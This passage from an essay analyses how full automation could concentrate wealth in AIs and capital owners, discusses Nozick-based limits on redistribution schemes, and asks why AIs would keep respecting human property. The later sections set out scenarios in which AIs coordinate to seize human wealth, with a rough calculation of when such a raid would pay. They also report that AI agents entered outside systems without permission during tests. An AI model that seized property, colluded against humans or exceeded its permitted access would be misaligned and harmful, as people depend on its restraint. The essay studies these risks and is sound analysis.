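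This section has so far considered only what a person's wealth can buy, but AIs may also be getting richer much faster than she is. Suppose AIs and humans both earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth, but AIs reinvest all their earnings while humans spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year. AI wealth then grows by 10 per cent a year and human wealth by 6 per cent. With continuous compounding, the ratio of human to AI wealth halves about every 17 years. If humans start with half of all wealth, after a century they hold 1.8 per cent of it, though they are about 400 times as wealthy as before.

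A larger starting share only delays the decline. If humans begin with 99 per cent of all wealth, they have about 64 per cent after a century and about 3 per cent after two.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that shares of wealth would instead stay roughly fixed, because AI would give everyone equally good investment advice and so the same return. But equal returns keep shares fixed only if everyone also saves at the same rate. AIs could save at a higher rate, because humans have to spend some of their income on food, while an AI that buys more chips is investing rather than consuming.

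Humans could slow the decline by spending less. Someone with $1 million could set aside $500,000 for necessities, which would support her for ever if their cost rose by 6 per cent a year, and leave the other half invested. The untouched half would grow as fast as the AIs' wealth, so her wealth relative to theirs would eventually fall by half but no further. Someone who starts with exactly $500,000 needs all of it to cover necessities. She can always afford them, but her wealth relative to the AIs' falls towards zero.

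Whether humans could live comfortably on invested capital or would be displaced depends on the price of necessities. Suppose the human population stays the same while its total wealth and yearly spending grow 400-fold on paper over a century. If the price of necessities rises by 2 per cent a year, humans' yearly spending buys about 55 times as many of them at the end of the century. If it rises by 9 per cent a year, their spending buys only a twentieth as many, and people who started with just enough have starved long before then.

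Humans' share of wealth matters most for land. If humans and AIs spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, humans with 1.8 per cent of the wealth get 1.8 per cent of the land. In the valley that is 5.4 hectares, enough to feed 27 people.

These growth rates can't continue forever if land stays scarce. If the AIs reinvested everything at a 10 per cent return and rents kept pace with their wealth, rents would also grow at 10 per cent, and land would have no finite price. Eventually the return has to fall or the AIs have to start consuming, but that might take more than a century, and it wouldn't give people back the land they had already sold.

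### Who owns capital now

People who already own capital have a much better prospect of living on it. Trammell and Patel argue in a December 2025 essay that full automation would make inherited wealth decisive. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. Extra hammers are not much use without extra workers to swing them, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose.

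Robots that can do all the work without people stay useful as they multiply, so the share of income that goes to their owners rises towards 100 per cent. A person's income then depends on what she owned at the start, how much of it she saves and how well she invests.

About 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, according to Trammell and Patel. In 2022, 42 per cent owned no stocks. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded stock held by American households, and the poorest half own 1 per cent.

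The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A home protects its owner against rising rents, but an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. Most of its value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of that Montana pasture. So a homeowner may have nearly enough wealth to live on by the formula above, but her house provides neither food nor income from AI.

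Small savers may find it hard to buy into the fastest-growing firms. The share of American corporate capital held by private firms, whose shares aren't traded on a stock exchange, has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of things like secret technology, which small investors can't easily value. Large investors can pay experts to examine a firm before they buy. Small savers get some access through listed companies that own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and AI might make it easier to pool small savings.

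Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the American figure for income would rise to about 0.75. It could go higher because stock ownership is much more concentrated than wealth overall.

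Poor countries could do even worse. For decades they have grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment that made their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, this catch-up stops, and each country's income stays roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help only to a limited extent, partly because foreigners own so many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

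### Would capital really take everything?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but doubts that it will reach 100 per cent. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital keeps accumulating without limit. Savers add capital only while its return covers both their impatience, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year, and depreciation. AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year because next year's model is so much better, so investors would need a return of about 33 per cent before depreciation, however many machines already existed. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income.

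This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must go to zero. It is less comforting for people who want to live on their investments, since the owner of a data centre has to replace it every few years and can't spend the money needed for that. Albrecht says land could also stop accumulation. Growth would then slow because land had become scarce, which is when people who don't own any would be in most trouble.

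In Stratechery, Ben Thompson complained that Trammell and Patel were worried about envy. He thinks people care more about how they compare with others than about how much they have. Air travel and smartphones would have amazed earlier generations, but people who see strangers on private jets every day still feel poor. He sees little reason for strict controls on capital just because some people have more, as long as everyone's material needs are met.

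In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that inequality isn't bad in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He worries more that great wealth turns into power. He also points out that people who own no capital and whose labour is worthless will die unless they receive charity from the state or private donors. Thompson's objection doesn't help them, because their problem is hunger rather than having less than other people.

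Zvi has a more basic complaint, which is that the essay takes for granted that humans will go on owning the capital. He lists this among its unstated assumptions, along with the idea that humans will make sensible investments in a world full of minds much cleverer than theirs. If AIs may own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs that have been told to seek them. (He and Thompson also doubt that today's property rights would survive, which is a separate question.)

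### Beren on passive owners

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that humans' share of capital would fall to roughly zero, citing an earlier argument by another AI researcher, Beren Millidge. Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans living on AI capital to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 or 200 years the aristocracy had become a minor force at best, even though factories and railways needed huge investments, which might have been expected to favor people who already had capital. In many countries this happened peacefully.

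Aristocrats had their money in land, while most of the growth came from new businesses. Beren thinks humans couldn't avoid the same mistake just by buying a bit of everything. An index fund holds established companies, and even today no fund can own shares in every start-up. A very profitable new firm may not need outside investors, because it can grow by reinvesting its earnings.

Passive owners also know less than the people who use their property. Everyone knew roughly what a field would yield, so a landlord could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything above what the farmer needed to live. But the landlord didn't know what a factory would earn. If a site was worth £1,000 a year to an industrialist and the landlord guessed £200, the industrialist kept the other £800 and could invest it. AIs that were allowed to keep property could likewise keep and invest the returns their human investors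 didn't know about, even if humans owned all the capital at first.

According to Beren, even a small loss of ownership to newcomers compounds over successive rounds of investment. If 1 per cent passes to them in each round, the original owners are down to half after 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents today get less than half of the value created by growth. If they kept exactly half in each round, they would have about 3 per cent after five. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so the original owners' share shrinks sooner.

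Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, finds a similar drift in a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom. Firms there pay a licence fee to the AI's foreign owner, who uses the money to buy shares in the country's capital. With a fee of about an eighth of national output, foreigners eventually own about 70 per cent of the capital. If the fee grows to between a quarter and half of output, they eventually own nearly all of it. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The process doesn't require anyone in the model to make a foolish investment or break a law, and it would work the same way if the AIs themselves collected the fees.

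Humans could lose control of companies before they lose ownership. Managers run a company day to day and know far more about it than its shareholders do. A shareholder with tiny stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to watch any of them. Beren expects owners to keep little beyond their legal title if the managers are AIs that work faster than any human can follow.

When Beren reposted the essay on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader replied that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that most noble families were no longer among the rich, and that conquest, revolution and land reform had ruined many of them. Neither side had good figures on what happened to a typical landowner. Losses from conquest, revolution and land reform also don't apply here, since AIs that respect property rights wouldn't take people's property. The history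 of the aristocracy is therefore decent evidence that passive owners lose their relative position, but much weaker evidence that they become poor.

Another reader thought that humans could keep most of the capital if they had loyal AIs. An aristocrat with a tenth of the country's capital would then also have a tenth of the industrialists working entirely for him. This is probably the best answer to the problem of ignorance, since a loyal AI could find the new firms and work out what a site was worth. But humans would still need to eat, so people with only just enough to live on would see their share of the capital fall.

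Beren thinks most people will probably live far better than they do today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He says their long-term survival depends on how intensely AIs compete with each other and how much the AIs want the same resources as humans, such as energy.

### Sellers, holdouts and non-owners

Suppose land in the valley rents for $50,000 a hectare and everyone expects rents to rise by 6 per cent a year. A hectare then sells for $1.25 million. A seller who gets this price can live on it for ever if the price of necessities rises at the same rate, because she then needs only $500,000.

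If the price of necessities rises by 9 per cent instead, she would need $2 million. Her money would still last about 98 years, long enough for her, but only about 23 years if she also had to support two children who will never find paid work. The land she sold would now be worth $5 million. If the firms also expected 6 per cent, nobody cheated her. The firms did better because they held the land when the forecast turned out to be wrong.

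The earliest sellers are in a far worse position. When the valley was still farmland, a hectare might have rented for $2,000 a year and sold for $50,000. That was a fair price, but it pays for less than three years of necessities at $20,000 a year. Any seller could have protected herself by keeping a fifth of her hectare. A late seller who did this would still have received $1 million for the rest.

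The holdouts have the best protection against hunger, because they eat from their own fields and any rent they collect rises with the price of land. Like Beren's aristocrats, a holdout owns an old form of capital and may miss most of the growth elsewhere. Her share of the world's wealth may become tiny, but she can still live off her field. The aristocrats lost ground partly because a factory needed little land relative to its output, whereas solar farms need a lot. Inheritance is a bigger threat to her family. One hectare feeds five people, so if she and her descendants each have two children, it can't feed all eight of her great-grandchildren.

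The 700 non-owners have nothing to invest, so it makes no difference to them whether capital earns 10 per cent or 50. In Song's model, once people's spending on automated goods has settled, each person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of her share of purchasing power and her share of the scarce asset. A holdout with little money still gets some of the good because she has land, and a seller gets some because she has money, but someone with neither gets none.

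A few non-owners might save enough before wages collapse, though the fruit picker on $5 a day can't save at all. A bookkeeper who earns $60,000 and invests $20,000 of it every year at 10 per cent would need about 27 years to build up enough to support her for ever, because the amount she needs rises by 6 per cent a year while she saves. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of a 20-year transition to full automation, wages collapse sooner than that.

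Supporting all 700 in this way would take $350 million. The 250 hectares that the firms bought are worth about $312 million at the same rates, so even all of that land would not be enough without a share in something else the firms own.

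## Ways to give everyone capital, and whether side-constraints allow them

The 700 non-owners have no capital to live on, so somebody else would have to provide it. People have been proposing ways to do this since the 1970s. Most of the plans rely on governments, which can tax people or create money, and a libertarian has to ask whether governments may do that.

### Albus's trusts

James Albus, an American robotics engineer, published one of the earliest plans, *Peoples' capitalism*, in 1976. As Moravec describes it, every citizen would get stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most would live on the dividends, and anyone who squandered the stock could work for other people. In the valley, a person who squandered her stock could not fall back on work, because nobody would pay her enough to live on.

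In *Path to a Better World*, Albus (2011) proposes that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, issue credit to local banks so that ordinary citizens could borrow to invest in approved funds. Profits would repay the loans, and the citizens would keep the rest. Because so much new money could push up prices, a second programme would withhold part of people's wages, with larger deductions for the well paid, and put it into five-year savings bonds.

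Suppose a non-owner borrows $500,000 at 6 per cent a year, invests it in a fund that earns 10 per cent, and withdraws nothing. After about 17 years the fund holds $2.8 million and she owes $1.4 million. If the price of necessities has also risen by 6 per cent a year, the $1.4 million left after she repays the loan is just enough to support her for ever. But she needs another source of income during those 17 years, and the plan works only if the government lends at well below the market return. If she had to pay 10 per cent, her debt would always equal the value of the fund. If everyone borrowed this much, investing the money would probably also raise share prices and lower the return.

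The compulsory savings clearly violate side-constraints, since the state takes control of people's wages for five years without their consent. The scheme would also fail once wages collapsed, because there would be nothing left to withhold. The loans are harder to judge. People with cash lose if prices rise, but that is only a price effect, and a private bank could make the same loans without wronging anyone. But a bank would have little reason to make them, since the borrower has no income and pays less than the bank could earn elsewhere.

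### Moravec's pension

Moravec would expand American social security, which mostly moves money from workers to retired people. He would add money from taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth, until almost everybody lived on a pension. He liked the word "pension" because it suggested a long, comfortable retirement for the whole "original-model human race".

Paying $20,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $6.8 trillion, or more than a fifth of what the country now produces. A rich country could afford that even without much growth. Paying the same to 8.3 billion people would cost $166 trillion, more than the whole world produces, so a worldwide pension of that size would have to wait until robots had made the world much richer. Moravec also expected that communities would compete for robot companies, and that those that taxed too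 heavily would drive the companies away.

The United States has begun giving children small amounts of capital. Under a 2025 tax law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. Michael and Susan Dell, who made their fortune in computers, promised $250 each to 25 million children, most of them too old to get the Treasury's money. At 10 per cent a year, $1,000 grows to about $6,000 by a child's eighteenth birthday, which would pay for less than four months of necessities even if prices hadn't risen. If prices rose by 6 per cent a year, the Treasury would have to put in about $240,000 to support the child for ever from that birthday. Nozick would object to the Treasury's $1,000, because it comes from taxpayers, but not to the Dells' $250.

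### A worldwide tax on capital

In their 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel recommend a high tax on capital, rising with a person's wealth. They prefer it to a tax on spending, partly because the rich could delay spending until a government with lower taxes took office. They also want to spread ownership of capital, so that ordinary people keep some economic power as well as an income.

The plan would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for everyone. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they expected, so taxing it shouldn't discourage saving much. But an inheritance tax would miss any wealth that AIs own themselves, because AIs don't have to die.

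The tax has to be worldwide because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but puts all her new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she has twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about a decade. If it earns 100 per cent, this takes at most a year. Robot factories also don't need to be near skilled workers, and some could operate in international waters or in space. Today other countries can pressure a tax haven because its economy is small, but one that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it.

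Nozick asked why national welfare states usually let people emigrate to avoid paying for the needy, but don't let them stay and opt out, if helping the needy is important enough to justify force. A worldwide tax would remove this inconsistency by leaving people nowhere to go, which Nozick would presumably have considered even worse.

Trammell and Patel also discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few huge companies, or even one, that would be publicly traded and regulated like utilities. Small savers could then invest in AI directly. Side-constraints would allow this if the present owners agreed, but it wouldn't help people who can't afford shares.

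Any plan that gives people capital only once has to deal with those who spend it. Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people may spend the assets that they and their heirs will always need. Such a limit would make the support last longer, but Nozick rejects laws that protect adults from their own decisions.

### Moravec's reliance on force

Moravec counted on government coercion to keep robots from displacing humans. Only humans could vote, and they would set the taxes. If a company misbehaved, people could punish it, "if necessary, by force purchased from other companies". But Nozick's side-constraints forbid using force against someone who has only competed successfully, so humans in Moravec's account survive by doing something Nozick thinks is wrong.

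The conflict is partly about whether the machines have rights. Moravec saw little wrong with keeping even very superior machines in bondage, since engineers could build them to enjoy it. Even if he was right, taxing the machines could wrong their human shareholders.

Moravec suggested building corporate law into the companies' character, which could almost remove the conflict with side-constraints. If founders who own the machines all agree to design a firm that wants to give half its profits to humanity, the firm will pay without anyone threatening it, and the founders will have wronged nobody. However, Moravec wanted the law to require such designs, so a founder who refused would still face force.

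### Taxes and forced labour

Nozick wrote that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor", which *Taxation Forced Labor and Theft* calls his best-known objection to taxation. He compares someone who works extra hours to pay for a film with someone who spends those hours watching the sunset. Most people wouldn't force the sunset watcher to work for the needy, so Nozick asks why they may take the filmgoer's extra earnings for the same purpose.

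One reply is that the filmgoer can avoid the tax by working less, while a forced labourer has no such choice. Nozick answers that the state still uses threats to limit her options to paying the tax or living on very little. *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* (Moore, 2021) defends the comparison through a series of cases. Nozick did allow taxes to pay for the minimal state, so he would let a government tax an AI firm to pay for the police who guard its granary, but not to feed the people outside. Moore suggests, however, that Nozick's arguments might rule out even the taxes for the minimal state.

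Nozick's comparison of taxation to forced labour seems to apply to AIs that own themselves, provided they have the traits on which he bases rights. An AI may never get tired, but if it has to spend an hour earning money to pay taxes, it can't spend that hour on its own plans. If the comparison holds, the machines' forced labour would fund Moravec's pension, even if they enjoyed the work.

Nozick's argument against taxing wages fits AIs that are property much less well, because their owner may not be working while they earn money. He said he would want to extend the argument to interest and profits, but he left that for a fuller discussion. One way to extend it is to suppose that the filmgoer spends her extra wages on a robot instead of cinema tickets. A tax on the robot's earnings then takes part of what she worked for.

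That argument is weaker when her grandson inherits the robot. According to Salsman, Nozick later changed his view of taxation and endorsed inheritance taxes. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he suggested that people should be able to pass on what they had earned but not what they had inherited. This change could matter a great deal if most AI wealth eventually belongs to heirs. But under Nozick's 1974 entitlement theory, taxing the grandson would still be theft, because his grandmother had every right to give him the robot.

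A tax on rent from unimproved land is the least like forced labour, because nobody made the land and the owner needn't do anything to collect the rent. Whether the state may impose one depends on how fully the owner owns the land. *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights* argues that full ownership of a resource is incompatible with a just tax on owning or using it, but that several slightly weaker forms of ownership allow one. Nozick's proviso already makes ownership of land less than full, so he could perhaps accept a tax that collected what owners owed under the proviso. But he doesn't support a tax on all rent, and he mentions Henry George's theory only as one that objections had defeated.

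A land tax is also practical, because owners can't move their land abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land. But the tax can't be higher than the rent, or nobody would want to own the land. If natural resources bring in about 5 per cent of the world's income, taxing all of that would give each person roughly $700 a year. In the valley, where land has become very scarce, the firms' 250 hectares bring in $12.5 million a year, or nearly $18,000 for each of the 700. So the tax would raise little today and much more later, when people were more likely to need it. Even then it would fall slightly short of the $20,000 that each of the 700 needs, and well short once the sellers had also run out of money.

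### Gifts, trusts and early contracts

Nozick does not object to gifts. A donor could buy the 140 hectares needed to feed the 700 non-owners and put the land in a trust that never sells it. The land would have cost $7 million when the price was $50,000 a hectare, and $175 million after the price rose to $1.25 million a hectare. A donor could therefore save many more people by acting early than by waiting until they were hungry.

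Supporting the whole world is much harder. A gift of $1 trillion comes to about $120 a person. If the trustees spent nothing and earned 10 per cent a year while the price of necessities rose 6 per cent a year, they would need about 208 years before they could support 8.3 billion people for ever. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. At a 10 per cent return, a fund under that rule would grow more slowly than the price of necessities, so it could never support everyone. Trammell and Patel point out that the rule would hardly matter if returns were many times higher, and they expect slow-spending charities to own a growing share of the world. Still, nobody has a duty to set up such a fund, and the non-owners would have no grounds for complaint if nobody did.

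Contracts could bring in much more if people made them before AIs became independent. Suppose the owner of an AI offers to free it in return for a tenth of its income, paid into a fund for all humans. If the AI can understand the offer and agrees, the fund has a claim that Nozick would consider enforceable, and collecting the money would no longer be taxation. If the AI isn't yet a person, its owner can build the payment into its goals instead. Trammell and Patel note that committing an AI to a policy may be much easier than committing a human to one.

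An AI might make copies that never agreed to the contract, so the contract would have to cover them, perhaps by forbidding the AI to create any copy that didn't accept the same terms. AIs under contract would also fall behind their competitors. An AI that earns 10 per cent a year and gives away a tenth of that income grows by 9 per cent a year. After a century it is only about 37 per cent as rich as an AI that started with the same amount and gave nothing away. The fund's income would still have grown about 8,000-fold, but AIs that owed nothing would be bidding for the same land. The contracts would work best if nearly every owner insisted on one, but side-constraints forbid forcing owners to do so.

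### Compensation for lost liberties

Compensation under the proviso doesn't depend on generosity, but only people who have lost more from civilisation than they have gained could claim it, as Nozick makes clear in his note on Fourier.

This makes the payment different from a pension for everyone. A seller with $1 million in the bank would get nothing until she had spent it. A non-owner would qualify when her wages collapsed and stop qualifying if she inherited a farm. The money would come from the owners who keep people off the land, so a firm that owned only asteroids would pay nothing, however rich it was. The duty would last as long as the owners kept the land and people still needed help, so it would be more permanent than most gifts. But the payment might be anything from a mouthful of bread to a basic living, depending on how we interpret the baseline.

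Davis goes further in *Nozick's Argument for the Legitimacy of the Welfare State* and finds an implicit argument for a welfare state in some of Nozick's central principles, but admits Nozick would probably disown it.

### Rectifying past injustice

The principle of rectification could justify much larger transfers. In the example, the valley's owners acquired their land justly, but much real land has changed hands through conquest, theft and fraud. Nozick asks what people owe for injustices their ancestors or government committed, and how far back to look, but he doesn't answer. Roughly, he wants to estimate what people would own if the injustice had never happened and give them that.

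Suppose landowners had stolen a quarter of the valley, 75 hectares, from the great-grandparents of the 700 non-owners. If the non-owners got it back, they could rent it out for $3.75 million a year, or about $5,400 each, a little over half the rent on the land needed to feed one person. The firms would have to give up land they had bought honestly, just as someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle has to return it.

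However, five sixths of the valley's owners sold to the firms. If the great-grandparents had kept their land, most of their descendants would probably have sold it too. So if the 700 were given what they would be estimated to own today, they might get mainly money, at whatever price the firms were paying when the others sold. At $50,000 a hectare, the 75 hectares would again come to about $5,400 each, but as a single payment.

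Detailed estimates like this are usually impossible, so Nozick considers a rough rule instead. If the worst-off people are the likeliest to be victims of injustice or their descendants, a society might make up for the past by arranging things so that its worst-off group does as well as possible. He warns that this rule may be implausible and that "socialism as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but he concedes that past injustice might require a more extensive state in the short run. He adds that nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular transfer programme unless it is clear that rectification couldn't justify it.

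This concession makes it much harder to sustain a confident libertarian objection to Albus's trusts or a capital tax in any real country. But it doesn't justify a permanent pension, because the state would have to shrink again once people had received what they were owed. Anyone who then sold her share to an AI at a fair price would have no further claim, and neither would her children.

### Apocalypse insurance

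Another way to get money from AI companies is to charge them for the risks they impose. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that risking other people's lives and property without being able to pay for the damage is a kind of theft. Ordinary liability insurance doesn't work if the risk is that everyone dies, because nobody would be left to collect. So he thinks companies should either pay people in advance for the risk of killing them or stop imposing that risk.

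A reader estimated the premium by taking a forecast that AI had a 0.38 per cent chance of causing an apocalypse by 2100, valuing the world at 20 times its yearly output, and spreading the cost over 77 years. The companies would owe about $100 billion a year, or $12 per person. Even if disaster were certain, the same method would give each person only about $3,200 a year. He admitted that his valuation was far too low because it left out the value of human lives. A higher valuation could make the payments enormous, but the companies probably couldn't afford them and would have to stop.

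Soares would let companies pay partly with shares in whatever their AI eventually earned, which might give everyone capital. The same reader saw a loophole, since a company already planning to give humanity 90 per cent of the universe could offer 91 per cent instead and pay nobody anything today. Another reader objected that a single rich person who wouldn't accept the risk at any price could make a company uninsurable. Soares replied that he was arguing only that even people who favour very free markets shouldn't let companies take such risks without paying for them, and wasn't proposing a finished policy.

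Nozick could accept much of this, since he thinks some actions are too risky to allow even with compensation. But he also holds that people who restrain someone merely because he might be dangerous have to compensate him for the disadvantages this causes him. So the public might owe money to a company it stops from building powerful AI, unless building it is too reckless to qualify for compensation.

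AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to cover extreme risks that ordinary insurers can't handle. Investors in these bonds put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. The money could help compensate survivors, but it wouldn't give anyone an income if the disaster never happened.

Even Soares's premiums would shrink as AI became safer. They compensate people for the risk that AI will kill them or destroy their property, not for losing a job or having to pay more for bread. If everyone knew that an AI would never use force or fraud, its premium would be zero, even if it were buying up all the farmland in a region.

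## Why AIs would go on respecting human property

Every plan for giving people capital assumes that they will be able to keep it. But someone who lives on rent and dividends may produce nothing that others need. If AIs could take her land and shares at little risk, they would need some reason not to.

Many economic forecasts don't explain why AIs would go on respecting human property. Zvi collected some exasperated replies to Trammell and Patel's essay that raised this point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, asked why people treat property rights under human law as "inviolable laws of physics". He compared relying on them to waving a card at the sea with "I OWN YOU" written on it in crayon. Jan Kulveit described two stages of wishful thinking. People first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable. When they give that up, they tell themselves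 that their shares in AI companies will always be valuable, because private property will always be sacred and human.

Yudkowsky is right that a legal title doesn't enforce itself. But AIs, unlike the sea, might own a great deal that they could lose, and the best arguments for expecting them to leave human property alone start from that possibility.

### Principle and self-interest

An AI might refrain from theft because it holds a moral side-constraint against it, in which case it won't take a field from an owner who refuses to sell, however much it would gain. Or it might care only about its own goals and obey property law because it finds that doing so serves them best.

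Restraint on principle doesn't depend on humans being useful or able to defend themselves, so it better protects those who are neither, but someone has to build it into the AIs. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AIs to be internally motivated to obey the law. This differs somewhat from Nozick's principle, because a law-abiding AI might carry out a legislature's order to confiscate the holdouts' fields, while an AI with a side-constraint against theft would refuse.

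The principle also has to survive in later AIs. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, doubts that it would. In the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he told Daniel Filan that the first AIs will probably be easy to align with human wishes. But he said that some kinds of AI will then multiply more than others, and that their values will drift as the rest of the neural network changes, because the values aren't stored separately.

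Even if AIs keep treating property rights as a side-constraint, it doesn't oblige them to stop others from stealing, so 99 of the valley's firms may do nothing while the hundredth takes the holdouts' land. A selfish AI could have more reason to intervene, since a thief that gets away with taking one field may try to take another. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without permission during tests, so current models don't respect property as scrupulously as the scenario assumes.

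### Retiring among robots

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for relying on self-interest in 2009. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want neighbours who paid well for their skills, sold good things cheaply and didn't rob them. They wouldn't look for a place where the people were stupid and sickly, or choose one by how its people answered a survey about values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about the market for her skills, but she would still want low prices and law-abiding neighbours.

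Hanson thinks humans will be like that retiree once robots are vastly more capable than they are. Above all, humans should want robots to keep the peace with them through the same law that robots use among themselves. Humans could then use their savings to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

A retiree can run out of money in a law-abiding country if rich locals bid up the rents, and humans outbid by AIs would have no other country to move to. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson treats being outbid as a separate fear from theft. In his example, other people's descendants are richer than yours and may outbid them for houses with a sea view. Your descendants would be better off if the others preferred mountains, so in this respect it is better if robots' tastes differ from ours. To people who worry about survival, he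 replies that interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings now and secure property later could support many descendants. The amount they would need depends on how fast the prices of necessities rise, but no amount is enough if the property isn't secure.

The comparison with pensioners doesn't by itself show that robots would respect human property. People protect pensioners today partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old too, and robots might have neither reason.

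### Law as a promise to side with the victim

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, at first found Hanson's claim unlikely but later partly changed her mind. A strong AI facing one weak human will rob him if his property is worth more than the trouble of taking it. Grace pointed out that this reasoning assumes a single robber and a single victim, and that a world with many powerful agents works differently.

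Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until a stronger one forms. Grace describes law as a way out of this, in which the members of a very large group commit to siding with whoever is being robbed in any smaller conflict. A gang that is stronger than its victim then has to face this much stronger group.

A majority could still break its promise and rob the rest. Grace gives two reasons why this would be difficult, neither of which depends on human kindness. First, plotters have to recruit a majority without alerting anyone who might report them, and the risk of exposure rises with every recruit. Second, if they succeed, they become a smaller group in which a new majority could do the same thing, and each member has to wonder who would be robbed next. Even plotters who feel safe will find it harder to recruit those who don't.

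A rough calculation shows how much of this fear it would take to protect humans. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). If the raid also creates a probability *p* that an AI later loses everything, the AI comes out ahead on average only if *p* is smaller than *h*. When humans own half of all wealth, the raid pays unless the added risk reaches 50 per cent. When they own 1.8 per cent, an added risk of 2 per cent makes it a bad bet. (This leaves out the damage from any fighting.)

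So theft would be most tempting while humans were still rich. Zvi similarly thinks that if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough by lawful means, AIs may agree to take it while respecting each other's property, as has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power.

### Assadi on the fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi develops the second of Grace's reasons. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. Expropriation is illegal, but the other 49 states could amend the constitution, and they could win a war with Alaska. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing, and there would be less for anyone to buy.

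His main evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. By the figures he gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. A civil war was under way, so expropriation can't account for all of this. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who were running the factories and growing the grain, whereas AIs that took property from humans who only collect rent wouldn't directly stop any work.

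Filan objects that AIs could protect the property of everyone who does something useful and take it from everyone who doesn't. An AI with a job wouldn't have to fear losing its own property under that rule.

Assadi answers that the AI won't always have a job. Suppose the weakest AIs still work. Better models will eventually replace them, and by then they will have savings, so they will be in the same position that humans are in now. A rule that allows robbing useless owners is bad for anyone who expects to become useless. Assadi thinks changing fashions could make old models obsolete even if technology stopped improving.

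This is a good reply as long as most AIs expect to fall behind. Filan then imagines that the strongest AIs, which will never be obsolete, do 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thinks the strong ones would still not rob humans, because the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages if they saw it happen. Filan points out that the strong AIs could destroy the strikers and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't replace the Alaskans like that. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own data centres, which are easier to ruin than land, and that small, cheap models might always be the best choice for repetitive work.

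By this point, whether humans keep their property depends on a labour dispute between two kinds of AI. The dispute could go well for humans, but they would have almost no influence over it.

### A natural place to stop

AIs that robbed humans would have much less fear of being robbed next if they could see that the robbery would stop there. A group that differs from everyone else in some obvious way can be treated as a special case, and Grace saw this as the main danger. If there were a clear line between humans and AIs, each AI would know which side the others were likely to take, so they could act together without a risky conspiracy. The robbery would also be a less alarming precedent, since no similar line would separate one group of AIs from another.

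Grace and Hanson therefore both recommend that humans and many kinds of AI live and trade together under the same institutions, so that most alliances include both. Present law does nearly the opposite, since humans can own property and AIs can't.

Assadi thinks this legal division is itself dangerous, because AIs that own nothing have nothing to lose from a revolt and all share a grievance. He cites Haiti, whose first ruler after the slave revolt, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. If AIs had property, he argues, "AIs against humans" would be only one of many possible divisions, and most natural divisions between groups never lead to war.

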